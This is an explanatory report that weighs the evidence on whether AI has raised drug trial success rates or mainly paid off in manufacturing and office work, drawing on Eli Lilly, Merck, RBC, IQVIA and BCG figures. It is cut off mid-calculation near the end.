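# Has AI improved drug trial success? Eli Lilly's May 2026 assessment and the evidence

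## What was said in May 2026, and how trial success is counted

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning models that learn patterns from large datasets, at nearly every stage of making a medicine. The models help to find molecules in the body for drugs to target, design compounds that act on them, choose patients for trials and run factories. More than 90% of drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and the few that do have to pay for the rest. AI-native biotechs, companies founded to discover drugs with AI, have raised money for over a decade by promising to improve those odds. Whether the odds have improved is a narrower question than whether AI is useful to drug companies, but much of the commentary in the spring of 2026 treated the two as the same question.

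### The Wall Street Journal article

On 2 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an article by Peter Loftus on what drugmakers had gained from AI so far. Diogo Rau, chief information and digital officer of the American drugmaker Eli Lilly, told Loftus that the benefits so far were "not actually in drug discovery" but in the rest of the process. Trung Huynh, an analyst at the investment bank RBC, said there was no definitive proof that AI improves outcomes. The newspaper also wrote that most of the payoff had come from back-office work and faster manufacturing, but it did not quote Rau or Huynh saying this.

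Rau's quoted words are about drug discovery, which in the industry means the work done before the first human volunteer takes a dose. They do not address trial success rates, so whether Rau is right about where the benefits have fallen is a separate question from whether drugs found with AI do better in trials. In October 2025 Lilly had announced a supercomputer built on Nvidia chips, due to start work by early 2026, on which its scientists would use models trained on millions of experiments. Rau told Fortune, in *Why big pharma is teaming up with AI giants* (2025), that people wanted a world-changing molecule "in another six months", and conceded that science takes time. By May 2026 the supercomputer could have been running for a few months at most, so the remark to Loftus is not an assessment of its results.

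Huynh, the only analyst the article named, made the claim that bears on trials. That claim is about the state of the evidence, so it would be true if AI did nothing for trial outcomes, and also if AI helped but too few drugs had finished their trials for anyone to be sure. Twelve days later, Alex Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, wrote of a "tantalizing benefit" for programmes that used AI. (The institute is the research arm of IQVIA, which runs trials for drugmakers and sells health data.) Huynh and Roland do not contradict each other, because a credible signal can still fall short of proof.

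Later summaries blurred these distinctions. The key points of The Decoder's *AI is saving pharma billions in manufacturing and back-office work* attribute to Rau the view that AI has "barely moved the needle" on discovery, which is stronger than a remark about where the benefits had so far appeared. They also state that there is no proof of AI making trials more successful, but omit Huynh's name and the word "definitive". They attribute RBC's estimate of about $90 billion in savings to "analysts" in general. The body of the article makes clear who said what, but someone who reads only the key points could easily conclude that Rau, Lilly's digital chief, thinks AI has failed to improve drug trials, which goes further than Rau's quoted words.

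### From a target to an approved drug

A new drug usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug should act on. Researchers choose it because they believe blocking or boosting it will change the course of a disease. Chemists then look for a compound that binds to the target, and keep altering it until it binds tightly, lasts long enough in the bloodstream, does not affect other proteins and does not poison the liver. Researchers then test the compound in animals.

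Human trials come in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose, traditionally in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of efficacy, whether the drug produces the intended benefit, and typically involves up to a few hundred patients. Phase III seeks to confirm that benefit in a larger trial, often with thousands of patients, that compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Each trial has an endpoint, the measurement that decides whether it has succeeded, such as survival or lung capacity after a year. If a drug succeeds in Phase III, the company applies to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, which approves or rejects the drug.

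Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, put the path from target to approval at 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, gives an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered Phase I in 2020 would reach the market around the end of 2030.

Estimates of cost differ much more. Wang and Ma's review gives an older figure of $2.6 billion per approved drug and a more recent mean of about $879 million, which is based on data from 2000 to 2018. Both figures include a share of the money spent on failed drugs, so a change in the failure rate also changes the cost per approved drug. This is one reason people move so easily between discussing failure rates and discussing costs.

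### Why drugs fail

The most cited breakdown of why drugs fail in trials comes from Duxin Sun and colleagues, in *Why 90% of Clinical Drug Development Fails and How to Improve It?* (2022). Using trial data from 2010 to 2017, they attributed 40 to 50% of failures to lack of efficacy, about 30% to unmanageable toxicity, 10 to 15% to poor drug-like properties (such as very low absorption in the gut), and about 10% to lack of commercial need or poor planning.

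These shares are uncertain because they rest largely on the reasons that companies give. Daniel Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, names lack of market potential as a leading cause of stopping a drug, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 10%. Part of the gap may come from how failures are labelled. Chancellor notes that many companies in cancer pursue the same targets, and only the drugs that stand out have reasonable commercial prospects. A drug that works, but no better than three rivals, could be recorded as either a failure of efficacy or a business decision.

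Still, lack of efficacy is the largest item in Sun's breakdown, and it covers two different problems. The compound may not act on the target strongly enough in patients, or it may act as intended but not help them because the target was never important to the disease. Better chemistry can fix only the first problem.

### Where AI can enter

AI can help choose a drug's target. Models search genetic data, protein measurements and the published literature for molecules whose activity tracks a disease. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, which had by then completed Phase II. AI proposed both the compound and its target, a protein called TNIK. If AI is to reduce the number of drugs that hit their target but help nobody, a good part of that reduction has to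 come from choosing better targets, because a wrong choice usually comes to light only in Phase II, years later.

Most of the technical literature is about designing the molecule. Some programs predict the shape of a target protein from its sequence of amino acids. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose second version predicts a static shape, although real proteins flex and shift when a drug binds to them. Other programs score existing compounds for how well they might bind, or predict how the body will absorb, break down and tolerate them. Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, propose new compounds. During training, the program adds random noise to known molecules in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the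 shape of the pocket on the target protein, to produce a molecule that should fit the pocket.

It is hard to judge how good the results are from a computer alone. The standard test set for such models, described in Wang and Ma's review, contains about 22.5 million computed fits between molecules and protein pockets. The scores for these fits are also calculated rather than measured in a laboratory, so a model that does well on them has matched the results of another program. Companies then make and test the best candidates, and some have reached patients. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, came from a computational design effort of this general kind.

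Researchers can also use AI to choose the disease or the patients. A model may predict that a known compound would work against an illness nobody had tried it on. Wang and Sun's table of small molecules that AI discovered or designed includes BXCL501, a new form of dexmedetomidine, a sedative that hospitals have used for decades. Researchers used AI to find a new use for that molecule, not to invent it. Picking patients can also improve a trial's chances without changing the drug. If a cancer drug helps only people whose tumours carry a certain mutation, a trial that enrols those people is far more likely to show a benefit than one that enrols patients regardless of mutation.

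Finally, companies use AI to run trials, including finding hospitals and volunteers, forecasting enrolment, checking data and drafting the documents that regulators require. Most of this saves time and money. It can also affect success, though less directly, because a drug that works can fail in a trial with a badly chosen endpoint or too few patients.

A drug is AI-derived if AI helped choose the target, design the molecule or choose the disease. A drug whose maker used AI only to run the trials does not count. There is no agreed threshold for how much AI must have helped, and the label covers both rentosertib and a repurposed sedative. Any success rate for AI-derived drugs as a group therefore averages over several uses of AI, which address different causes of failure and might have quite different effects.

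### The success rates, and how they multiply

The phase success rate is the share of drugs finishing a phase that move on to the next step. It reflects the company's decision to continue, so it is not quite the same as the share of trials with good results. A company can drop a drug that did well if a rival reaches the market first, or continue with one that did poorly.

The likelihood of approval is the chance that a drug entering Phase I is eventually approved. Analysts find it by multiplying the success rates of all the steps. The figures that most of the literature quotes come from BIO's report on 2011 to 2020, which used Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug programmes. It covered 12,728 moves from one stage to another or out of development, in 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies. A programme here means one drug for one disease, so a drug that its maker tries in three cancers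 counts three times. The four rates were 52.0% for Phase I, 28.9% for Phase II, 57.8% for Phase III and 90.6% for the regulator's review:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

That is 7.9%, the number BIO itself gives. (Wang and Sun's review repeats the rates for the first two phases but puts the overall figure at 8.1%, which the four rates do not produce.)

Chancellor, who works at Citeline, the company behind Biomedtracker, has since published rates for 2014 to 2023, based on 10,954 programmes. Multiplied together, these rates give 6.7%. The table compares the two periods and shows how 1,000 hypothetical drugs would fare in each.

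| Step | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Left of 1,000 | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 79 | 91.8% | 67 |

Because the rates multiply, improving any one of them by a tenth improves the overall likelihood of approval by a tenth. In 2011–2020 that likelihood was 7.9%. If no drug had failed Phase I and the other rates had stayed the same, it would have been 15.1%. The same calculation gives 13.6% for Phase III, 8.7% for regulatory review and 27.2% for Phase II. Nobody expects any of these rates to reach 100%, but Phase II has the most room to improve, so a claim that AI has greatly improved the odds of approval needs support from Phase II results more than from any other kind.

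Multiplying the phase success rates also assumes that drugs now entering Phase I will do as well in later phases as today's late-stage drugs are doing. Most drugs in Phase III during a given decade entered Phase I before that decade began, so the product does not describe any actual group of drugs. The assumption is a tolerable approximation for the industry as a whole, but it is much less reliable for a new class of drugs, few of which have reached the later phases.

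### A base rate that moves

Any claim that AI-derived drugs do better must compare them with other drugs, whose success rate has been falling. The likelihood of approval was 10.4% in the 2014 Biomedtracker analysis, 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. The last two analyses each cover ten years and share seven of them, so the newest programmes must have done noticeably worse than the oldest to lower the average that much. The rate also depends on which companies are counted. For 14 large pharmaceutical companies, the clinical success rate was 10.8% from 2018 to 2022.

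Chancellor's explanations for this decline have little to do with AI, so the decline alone does not show that AI has failed to help. The steepest fall came in Phase I, where more than 75% of programmes moved on in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Phase I used to be a safety check on healthy volunteers. Companies now increasingly enrol patients in it and look for early signs that the drug works, which lets them stop weak candidates before the expensive trials begin. A lower Phase I rate can therefore be a sign of better judgement. Chancellor worries more about Phase III, where the rate has also dipped and each failure costs the most.

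The mix of diseases has shifted too, with a growing share of programmes in cancer. The likelihood of approval is 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. The shift towards cancer alone can lower the industry's overall likelihood of approval, even if no disease has become harder to treat. Chancellor also allows that companies may simply have made the easier drugs first.

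More recent figures from the IQVIA Institute's own tracking are less gloomy. *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, which the institute published in April 2025, attributes a rise in productivity during 2024 to higher Phase III success rates. Roland describes industry-wide rates as holding steady in 2025. It would be hasty to credit AI with the recovery or blame it for the decline. Given these shifts, a fair comparison has to match AI-derived drugs with others from the same years and for the same diseases, and from companies that used Phase I for the same purpose.

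### Faster, cheaper or more successful

Companies report that AI saves time, saves money and produces more drugs that work, and they often treat these gains as the same. A programme can make any one of these gains without the others.

Designing a drug faster does not make it more likely to pass human trials. Recursion, one of the earliest AI-native biotechs, designed an experimental cancer drug in 18 months, against an industry average of about four years, according to The Decoder. The drug still has to go through human trials. Roland found that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025 even though development timelines lengthened to match the longest of the past decade. The IQVIA Institute reported that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months.

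Cost is harder to separate from success, because failures account for so much of it. Some savings are unrelated to success. Lilly's digital twin, a computer model of its production process for the active ingredient in Zepbound, helps the company make more of a drug that regulators have already approved. Stopping bad drugs sooner can also save money without producing more medicines. Suppose a company with the industry's 2011–2020 rates learns to spot in Phase I some of the drugs that would have failed in Phase II. Its Phase I rate might drop from 52% to 40%, and its Phase II rate rise from 28.9% to 37.6%. The company avoids many Phase II trials, but the product of the two rates is the same as before, and so is the likelihood of approval. Someone who looked at only one phase would wrongly conclude that the company's success had risen or fallen sharply.

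Huynh's remark is part of a dispute about trial success. In an essay for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Szalay writes that AI could make new drugs fail less often in clinical trials, though it will not eliminate the trials. Szalay also notes that the cost of new approvals had largely stabilised by the end of the last decade, but getting a drug to market remained risky.

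A higher success rate could mean only that companies took fewer risks. Chancellor reports that some people think companies that chase the likelihood of approval end up avoiding risk, and in the extreme would develop only near-copies of existing drugs. Obesity and Alzheimer's disease both had poor records that put investors off, and a company aiming for a good average would have avoided them. If AI-derived drugs succeed more often because their makers chose well-understood targets, that choice explains at least part of the improvement. Showing that AI itself has improved the odds would require AI-derived drugs to get through Phase II and Phase III more often than other drugs of comparable risk for the same diseases.

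## The case that AI pays in factories and offices

Lilly's case for AI in the factory grew out of a shortage of tirzepatide, which it sells as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity. Tirzepatide is a GLP-1 drug, an injection that imitates a gut hormone to curb appetite and control blood sugar. Demand for it exceeded supply from late 2022 through 2024. While the FDA listed the drug as scarce, compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines themselves, could under certain conditions sell their own versions despite Lilly's patents. David Ricks, Lilly's chief executive, said in Goldman Sachs' *Eli Lilly Is Aiming at the Biggest Health Needs*, an interview from about 2024, that the company shipped every unit it made. A company in that position can raise its revenue without discovering a new drug by getting more doses out of its existing plants.

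### The tirzepatide digital twin

In MedCity News' *Lilly's Chief Information & Digital Officer*, Rau described how Lilly did this. Engineers had designed and tested a production process they believed was already optimal. One piece of equipment was on the critical path, the steps that determine how long the whole process takes, so saving time there could increase output. The team built a software model of that machine, then of the materials going into it and the steps around it. The finished model, the digital twin, closely predicted temperatures and other measures of the real process.

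The team then ran a huge number of simulations, changing the equipment configuration and process steps each time. Engineers could have tried only a few of these variations on the real line, because each attempt would have interrupted production and used up ingredients. Rau said the best arrangement in the simulations was "quite a bit better" than the existing one.

Scot Lindsey, who runs information systems for Lilly's manufacturing and quality operations, seems to describe the same project in Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly taps AI, digital twin technology to boost manufacturing capacity*. Lilly tried the predicted settings in a pilot, found that they worked, and then introduced them in full production. Lindsey said this brought a "tremendous reduction" in the time the bottleneck step took. Rau told Forbes in March 2026 that the result had looked too good to be true until the physical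 process matched it. Griffin (2026) reposted the interview as *Eli Lilly accelerates drug manufacturing of GLP-1s with Digital Twins*.

Neither Rau nor Lindsey specified what kind of model the twin was, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Some twins rely mostly on conventional physics. Digital Twin Consortium's *Biopharm Manufacturing* describes one for production tanks, designed to Lilly's requirements. It calculates how liquid and gas move through the tank, how bubbles merge and break apart, and how much oxygen passes into the liquid, so staff can read off conditions where they have no instruments. Engineers did such calculations long before the current wave of machine learning. But Rau said that Lilly "layered" AI onto the process to copy it virtually, so the tirzepatide twin probably combined AI with conventional physics.

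The term "digital twin" is also used loosely. In European Pharmaceutical Review's *EPR Podcast Episode 12*, Loredana Vagaggini of the British drugmaker GSK distinguishes a digital model, which is a virtual copy, from a digital shadow, which receives live data from the real process, and a full digital twin, which also sends data back. Lilly could have found its better settings with a good digital model alone. Lindsey also describes a more ambitious use, in which software takes in live readings from the line and predicts when staff should step in. Staff still have to understand the reason for a recommendation before acting on it, because Lindsey does not want "any black box" in a drug factory.

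### Cameras, forecasts and a French plant

Lilly sells much of its tirzepatide in autoinjectors, single-use pens that deliver one dose. As each pen leaves the line, cameras take 70 or 80 photographs of it from all angles within a few hundred milliseconds, and software searches the images for breakages and other flaws. Rau told MedCity News that AI had "basically eliminated" defects in medicine containers, but gave no defect rates from before and after. Other changes, such as better glass, could also reduce defects. Still, Lilly could not have hired people to do this inspection, because no one could look at 70 images of every pen at the speed of a production line.

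Lilly also uses AI to forecast demand. A plant that makes several strengths of a drug has to decide weeks or months ahead how much of each to produce, and a wrong guess leaves some pharmacies short while stock piles up elsewhere. Rau said the software had "definitely outperformed humans" at predicting demand and at finding patterns in the supply chain. Forecast accuracy should be easy to measure by comparing forecasts with actual sales, but Rau gave no error rates either.

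Ricks has been more specific. At a Lilly plant in France, software detects delays of less than a second in feeding the production machines, which people soon get bored of watching for. Ricks told Goldman Sachs that acting on its findings had improved yield by 5 to 7%. That is the only percentage a Lilly executive has given for AI's effect on output in these interviews. The figure predates the account of the tirzepatide twin and concerns a different technique.

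### Why factories suit AI

Rau attributes these results to manufacturing being a repeatable process. A production line does the same thing thousands of times, so a model has many examples to learn from, and what it learns from last month's batches mostly applies to next month's. Drug discovery offers far fewer examples of success, and they come from different diseases.

Factories also produce plenty of data. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Eli Lilly's Making Peptides Faster And More Reliably* describes a Lilly system for making peptides, short protein-like molecules such as tirzepatide. Most plants make these drugs in separate batches, but Lilly's system runs continuously. Instruments analyse the mixture as it reacts, and operators can correct the proportions of the ingredients by adjusting a pump. With that many measurements, a company can build a model of the process and quickly see where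 the model is wrong.

The speed at which predictions can be checked probably matters most. When Lilly's twin predicted a faster way to run the bottleneck step, the company could test it in a pilot. If the prediction had been wrong, Lilly would have lost some time and materials. A model's choice of drug target, by contrast, usually gets no real test until Phase II. Factory models can therefore be corrected many times while one idea about a disease is being tested.

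Demand for tirzepatide also already existed. The drug had been through its trials and regulators had approved it, so Lilly did not have to wonder whether the extra doses would help anyone. This is a large part of why AI made money in the factory first, and it would be true even if AI were equally good at both jobs.

Sarah O'Keeffe, another Lilly executive, went further than Rau. She told Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) that scientists were choosing targets and designing molecules extremely fast, and that the bottleneck had moved to working out how to make the molecules at scale. Some were so unfamiliar that neither Lilly nor its outside manufacturers had the right equipment. Her account conflicts slightly with Rau's comment that the benefits so far were not in discovery, but both could be true if discovery has become faster without yet producing more approved drugs.

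### How much of the extra output came from AI

Rau told Forbes that in 2025 Lilly made more product than it could have without AI, and that the difference was large enough to be "material" in its earnings reports. In financial reporting, information is material if a reasonable investor would want to know it, and there is no fixed percentage threshold. Rau declined to tell Forbes or MedCity News how many extra doses Lilly made, and Lindsey did not quantify the time saved.

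According to PYMNTS's *Lilly and Novo Show How AI Is Rewiring Big Pharma*, Mounjaro's annual sales doubled to $23 billion, while Zepbound's rose from $4.9 billion to $13.5 billion. Together the two drugs brought in about $20 billion more than the year before. If AI raised the output of both by the 5 to 7% that Ricks reported from France, and Lilly sold every extra dose at the usual price, AI would account for $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion of sales. That is enough to matter to investors, but only about a tenth of the growth. PYMNTS writes that the results of Lilly's factory AI "showed up in revenue" and then lists the full sales figures, which could lead a reader to credit AI with far more than Rau did.

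Saving a lot of time on one step may not increase output by much. If the slowest step takes ten hours and the next slowest takes eight, halving the slowest step raises output by 25%, because the eight-hour step now sets the pace. Lilly would have to speed up that step too to get the full benefit. Lindsey's "tremendous reduction" could therefore be accurate even if it led to only a modest number of additional doses.

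Lilly was also expanding production in more conventional ways. Eli Lilly's *Supply* (2026) attributes the end of the shortage to greater capacity for making the active ingredient and the finished drug, new production lines and a wider choice of formats. Lilly added more filling and packaging lines in 2025. With the same capacity, it can fill vials and multi-dose pens in higher volumes than autoinjectors, so changing the packaging alone can raise the number of doses. The FDA also approved a plant Lilly had bought in Kenosha, and did so earlier than planned. Lilly states that the twin "directly increased" the volume of doses, but it lists the twin among these other causes and does not say how much of the increase came from it.

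Only part of Lilly's factory spending competes with AI as an explanation for its output in 2025, though. The company has announced more than $55 billion of manufacturing investment since 2020, but much of that had produced nothing by the end of 2025. Scrip's *Lilly Commits Another $5.3bn To Tirzepatide Supply Expansion Effort* reports that the Indiana site would start supplying tirzepatide in 2026 and scale up into 2028. Construction in Pennsylvania began only on 12 November 2026, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly breaks ground in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley on a $3.5 billion site* (2026). The 2025 output came from older plants and recent additions to them, which is where a better process would have made a difference. The causes will become harder to separate because Lilly is building AI into its new sites from the start, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly scales global manufacturing with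 learn once, deploy everywhere approach* reports for the Pennsylvania site.

Without the twin, Lilly's engineers might still have found improvements using older methods. Rau said that the threat of a shortage made the company re-examine a process it had considered finished, and that second look might have been enough to produce some gain. Lilly maintains that the twin produced higher volumes than traditional optimisation could have, but it has not published a comparison of the two. The pilot must have given Lilly a fairly good measurement of the new settings against the old, at least for the bottleneck step. Outsiders cannot check the size of the gain until the company releases that measurement.

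I would expect the gain itself to be real.

The mechanism is specific, two executives describe it in much the same way, and Lilly could test the prediction in its own plant. The size of the effect is still unknown, and "material" could mean anything from a few hundred million dollars to several billion.

### Reports, narratives and sales visits

There are more figures for office work than for factories, and most of them concern writing. After each trial, a company prepares a clinical study report, a long document for regulators that describes how the trial ran and what it found. The American drugmaker Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, has built a tool that writes the first draft with a large language model. A medical writer selects the trial's plan and its tables of results, and the software produces a draft in 14 sections, including efficacy, safety and conclusions,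 which the writer then corrects.

Merck reports that the average time to produce a first draft, including full human review, fell from 180 hours to 80, which cut the calendar time from 2–3 weeks to 3–4 days. Errors in data, citations, terminology and typography fell by half overall. This is a much better kind of evidence than Rau's because it compares a defined task before and after.

The software may not account for all of the 100 hours saved. McKinsey, the consultancy that developed the tool with Merck over 18 months, says the two companies also redesigned roles, reworked processes and retrained the writers. Some of those changes might have saved time without AI. Both companies also have an interest in the result, and McKinsey sells this sort of work. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes an outside test of the model's summaries, but the test checked their accuracy and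 not how many hours they saved.

Merck's saving of 56% is probably above average. Timothy Martin of Yseop, which sells writing software to drugmakers, told Drug Discovery and Development that savings on large regulatory documents could reach 50 to 70%, but that about 30% was more typical for clinical study reports. A vendor has little reason to understate the savings, so the 30% figure is probably not an underestimate.

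Martin expects more from short, repetitive documents. Companies write patient narratives, which describe what happened to individual people in a trial. A writer at Lilly told Yseop that each one used to take at least four hours. A large trial can require tens of thousands. At four hours each, 10,000 narratives take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Software that did half of that work would save a company a substantial sum on a single trial.

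Merck also argues that faster reports bring medicines to patients sooner. Its tool saves 10 to 18 days on a first draft, while an average drug takes more than ten years to get from Phase I to approval. This speeds up approval only if the rest of the application is ready before the report. Stephanie Bova, digital transformation officer at Lilly's Danish rival Novo Nordisk, says reaching the market a week earlier is worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in peak revenue.

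PYMNTS reports that Novo has also begun using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for analysis it used to send to several hundred contractors. Another Novo tool, Found Data, runs on Anthropic's Claude model and let scientists search decades of past trial results for patterns they had missed. Novo restricted access to it because running it at scale cost more than it was worth. Bova described a "mad dash" to find uses for AI without asking whether they justified the time and money. Few companies talk publicly about tools they have cut back, so published examples almost certainly make office AI look more reliable than it is.

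The evidence is thinner for sales and administration. Merck gives its sales representatives a chatbot that summarises relevant information, and uses AI to help prepare and review promotional material. It reports that the content is better and reaches doctors faster, but gives no figures for visits, prescriptions or cost. Deloitte's *Realizing transformative value from AI* (2024) predicted that finance, human resources and IT would see the quickest returns of any part of a drug company, because savings there do not depend on long-term capital spending. Deloitte expected supply chains to take longer because their savings do depend on it. Lilly's digital twin avoided the need for such spending by changing how existing equipment ran, which may be why it paid off sooner than Deloitte's reasoning would suggest.

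### RBC's $90 billion

The largest number in the debate is RBC's early 2026 estimate that AI could save American drug companies about $90 billion over five years. This is a forecast, but The Decoder's headline about AI "saving pharma billions" in manufacturing and back-office work makes it easy to mistake the estimate for money already saved.

Yahoo Finance's *Large cap pharma defensive AI winner, says RBC* reports that RBC expects AI to shorten preclinical work, the laboratory and animal research before human trials, by 30 to 40%. RBC also expects AI to cut development costs by 20 to 30% through more efficient trials and raise manufacturing margins by two to three percentage points. If those margins are a share of sales, a company with Lilly's annual revenue of $65 billion would gain $1.3 billion to $2 billion a year from the manufacturing improvements.

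Only the last of these three assumptions is about factories, and none is about office work outside research and development. A good part of the $90 billion would therefore have to come from cheaper research and trials. RBC's estimate gives little support to the view that AI pays mainly in factories and offices, although news coverage has presented the estimate alongside that view.

RBC also did not assume a higher success rate, so its forecast does not conflict with Huynh's remark about trial outcomes. RBC added that Lilly and Merck were already moving AI-designed molecules into human trials more quickly, but this concerns only their speed in reaching trials.

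RBC estimates that the savings would raise earnings per share, a company's profit divided by the number of its shares, by 5 to 13%. It also expects the companies' estimated value to rise by 12 to 25%, using a method that adds up all future profits but gives less weight to distant ones. Value can rise by a larger percentage than near-term profit if the savings continue and grow after the five years.

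The profit figures are at least plausible. Spread evenly over five years, $90 billion is $18 billion a year. Deloitte put the average operating profit of the ten largest drug companies at $20 billion to $25 billion in 2022, so $18 billion would be 7 to 9% of their combined total. The match is rough, since those ten are not all American and RBC's figure also covers smaller companies. It shows only that the estimate is internally consistent, not that trials will become 20 to 30% cheaper. RBC's timing looks optimistic, especially for the preclinical savings. A drug that leaves the laboratory a year early in 2027 still has to go through human trials, so most of the revenue from its earlier launch would arrive after the five years end.

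Other forecasts are very different. *Re-inventing pharma with artificial intelligence*, from PwC's consulting arm, Strategy&, projects $155 billion in additional operating profit in the United States by 2030 if companies meet the demanding condition of adopting AI throughout their operations. It assigns 26% of the total potential to research and development, 24% to sales and marketing, and 11% to support functions such as finance and human resources, leaving 39% for the rest of the business, including manufacturing. About three quarters of the gain would fall outside research and development, which fits Rau's view much better than RBC's assumptions do.

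The brokerage Bernstein is more cautious about research savings. According to AllMind's *AI to accelerate drug development, boost pharma profits by 10%, Bernstein says*, Bernstein expects AI to cut research and development spending by about 5% and raise operating profits by more than 10%, partly because drugs that reach the market sooner have longer to sell before their patents expire. RBC's 20 to 30% applies only to development costs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and forecasts this far apart mostly reflect the forecasters' assumptions.

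There is weaker evidence that companies have already gained from AI. IntuitionLabs' *Pharma R&D Spending* cites a mid-2026 Deloitte survey in which 71% of life sciences executives reported progress in deploying AI, but only 45% reported measurable improvements in performance. The consultancy ZS found that research leaders describe many of their own figures for the return on AI as "finger-in-the-air estimates".

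Boston Consulting Group reached a more encouraging finding, reported by Pharmaceutical Executive, that "AI-first" drug companies have revenue 5 to 15% higher, though only a small group of companies has got that far. It is unclear whether AI raised their revenue, because companies with fast-growing sales can also afford to spend more on AI. Lilly would look like a success for AI on almost any such measure, but most of its recent growth came from tirzepatide, a drug it first tested in people in about 2016.

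## The case that AI-derived drugs already succeed more often

Some consultants, investors and data companies argue that AI has already raised drugs' chances of working in patients, which faster production lines and cheaper paperwork do not affect. They cite counts of AI-derived drugs that have finished trials. In the two counts that include success rates, AI-derived drugs got through Phase I much more often than other drugs, and through Phase II about as often.

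### The 2024 count

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and elsewhere, published the first count in the journal *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They used drugs from AI-native biotechs as a guide to the whole industry and left out those that large drug companies had found with AI. They sorted the drugs by what AI had contributed: the target, a small molecule, a biologic (a large molecule made by living cells, such as an antibody), a vaccine, or a new use for an existing drug. One drug could belong to several groups.

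*Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a news summary of the paper, reports that 75 such drugs had entered human trials since 2015 and that the number was growing by more than 60% a year. About half of those in Phases I and II were for cancer. By December 2023, 24 drugs had completed Phase I, and the authors judged 21 of them successful. They reported this 87.5% success rate as 80 to 90%, compared with historical averages of roughly 40 to 65%. Four of the ten drugs that had completed Phase II succeeded, a 40% rate that the authors considered ordinary because they put the industry's usual rate at 30 to 40%.

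They had no Phase III record, so they projected the overall chance of reaching the market by combining their own rates for the first two phases with the historical rate for Phase III. Santoro (2026), in an essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, reports that this chance rises from about 5–10% to 9–18%. The news summary calls the increase a doubling of research productivity, while Santoro describes it as "positive but modest". The authors warned that their sample was small and that the rates might change significantly as more drugs finished trials.

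### The IQVIA Institute's comparison

The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) has a better-designed comparison than the one by Jayatunga's team, which compared AI-derived drugs with industry-wide averages. The institute compared AI-enabled programmes at emerging biopharma companies, the industry's smaller firms, with programmes that did not use AI at companies of the same type and size. It also checked that AI had been involved, whereas a broader survey would have relied on companies' claims.

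For the latest three-year window, Roland reports a Phase I success rate of 75% for the AI-enabled programmes. Their Phase II rate was on par with their peers', and too few had moved through Phase III to analyse. Roland calls the Phase I advantage "substantial" and the cohort "relatively small", but gives neither the comparison group's rate nor the number of programmes. The institute's public list of findings also omits both, and the institute licenses the full report for individual use only. A 75% success rate would be much more impressive against a comparison rate of 50% than against one of 65%.

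We can learn very little about AI from the industry's steady success rates, because AI-derived drugs are such a small part of the total. Chancellor's analysis covered almost 11,000 programmes, while the largest recent count with named authors includes 117 AI-derived drugs. If 1% of programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% and the others stayed at 47.3%, the industry's rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice among ordinary year-to-year changes.

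### Newer counts

Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* presented that larger count at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that it covered 117 drugs at 63 companies, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. Completing a phase does not mean succeeding in it, so these figures cannot update the 2024 success rates. However, the data needed for a much better estimate of the Phase I rate probably exist. If someone published the outcomes of all 60 drugs and 52 had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 94%, given statistical uncertainty.

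The count of eight Phase II completions is odd, because Jayatunga's team had already found ten over two years earlier. The total number of completed trials cannot fall, so the two teams must have used different rules about which drugs or trials to include. Other trackers disagree by even more. Medspark, a tracker cited by IntuitionLabs, put the number of AI-designed programmes in trials at about two dozen in late 2023 and more than 173 in early 2026. Jayatunga's team counted 75 drugs that had entered trials by late 2023. At most nine of those had completed a phase and failed, so drugs that had dropped out can hardly explain the gap between 75 and two dozen.

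### Why a better Phase I rate could mean more medicines

Proponents have a plausible explanation for the Phase I results. Making a compound bind more tightly may also make it harder to absorb or more toxic, and models can score thousands of variants on all of these properties before anyone makes one. Jayatunga's team suggested that AI may be better at choosing molecules that balance these properties well, so that fewer fail in Phase I. Toxicity and poor drug-like properties together cause roughly 40% of the failures in Sun's breakdown, so better chemistry could prevent many of them.

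This explanation also fits the Phase II results. In the IQVIA cohort, AI most often designed a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew, and chose the target in a smaller share of programmes. If AI mainly improves the molecule, it should reduce safety problems in Phase I but have little effect on how often the drug helps patients.

Even so, more drugs reaching Phase II at an unchanged success rate would mean more approvals. Suppose the Phase I rate rises from 52.0% to 87.5% and the other rates stay at their 2011–2020 levels:

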